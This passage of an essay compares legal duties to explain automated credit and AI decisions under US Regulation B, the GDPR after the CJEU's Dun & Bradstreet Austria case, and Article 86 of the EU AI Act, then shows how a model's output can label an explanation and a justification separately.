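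ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (July 2026) applies the rule to a mortgage applicant with a good income and temporary residence. The bank refused the application because it couldn't tell whether the income would continue. It shouldn't give "insufficient income" as the reason on the notice, because that would be inaccurate, even if it sounds plausible.

The required explanation is fairly thin. A notice may give "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, and the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. It also allows different ways to pick the principal reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. These can give different answers, as in this invented case:

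| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debt | 20 | 30 | 32 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 12 | 25 |

The applicant falls furthest short on debt, by 10 points, when compared with those who just passed, but on residence, by 15 points, when compared with all applicants. Both factors lowered her score, but which one ranks first depends on the comparison group.

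The duty to give reasons has survived recent rule changes. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars on credit refusals, one of them about complex algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list, but this didn't change the regulation itself. Amendments to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026 and face a court challenge, as National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* reports, but they mainly concern discrimination, discouraging applicants and special credit programmes.

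European law addresses this through data protection. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Her score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and an Austrian court found this insufficient. The case, C-203/22, reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which had to interpret her right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

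According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (February 2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used, and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. Just handing over an algorithm isn't enough. If the company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

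A customer also needs a way to check whether the account she receives is true. In the same case, an expert appointed by the court in Vienna proposed giving her the formula, the value assigned to each piece of her data, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the surrounding months. The judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), records that the list was meant to let her verify the information, so the expert was in effect proposing a test of faithfulness.

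Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right. A person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no amendments to it. The article doesn't give its own start date, which depends on the Act's general timetable.

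Its wording could cover both explanation and justification. Describing the system's role requires an explanation, while the main elements of a decision could include a human official's reasons for acting on the output. The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) wants the information to let people challenge decisions effectively, which would require enough of both.

| | US credit notices | GDPR, after C-203/22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
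|---|---|---|---|
| What the person must learn | Principal reasons actually used | Procedure and principles actually applied, and how they used her data | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| What would have changed the result | Not required | May be appropriate | Not mentioned |
| How sure the model was | Not required | Not mentioned in the Court's summary | Not mentioned |

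None of these texts requires the model's uncertainty to be stated, though some of the information they do require comes close. US lenders must separately disclose a credit score they used, and the Austrian company's score was itself a forecast of how likely the customer was to behave in a certain way. But neither a score nor a counterfactual shows how firmly the data support the prediction. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with more than a 5% chance of default, and its model puts two applicants at 5.1%, the first based on thousands of similar borrowers and the second on a handful. Both applicants could learn that a slightly higher income would have been enough, without the second learning that their estimate was little better than a guess.

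### Giving both accounts together

A single output can contain an explanation and a justification if it labels them clearly. For the town, with the evidence weighted as in the original example, it might read:

The model's verdict is "true", with a probability of 67%, leaving 33% for "false". The **explanation** is what led the model to this verdict. Removing each of the four pieces of evidence in turn showed that the rise in school enrolment moved the model most towards "true" and the new water connections moved it a little further, while the shorter electoral roll and the fall in bus journeys moved it back. The **justification** is why one might believe the verdict. More children enrolled and more homes got water, as one would expect in a growing town, although the other two figures point the other way. The 67% already takes all four figures into account, and of past claims that the model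 called true with about this probability, 64% were true. Official population figures would settle the question.

The explanation needs support from experiments with the model, so it isn't enough to ask the model for a paragraph labeled "explanation". The justification needs support from the original figures and the model's record, which the output can link to or show beside the verdict. The sentence about all four figures is meant to stop readers from counting the evidence twice.

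Separate labels are most useful when the explanation and the justification give different reasons for the answer. Suppose experiments showed that the model answered "true" mainly because that option came first in its instructions. The explanation would have to include this. The justification could still cite the school and the water company, but the reader would know that the 67% didn't come from weighing them.
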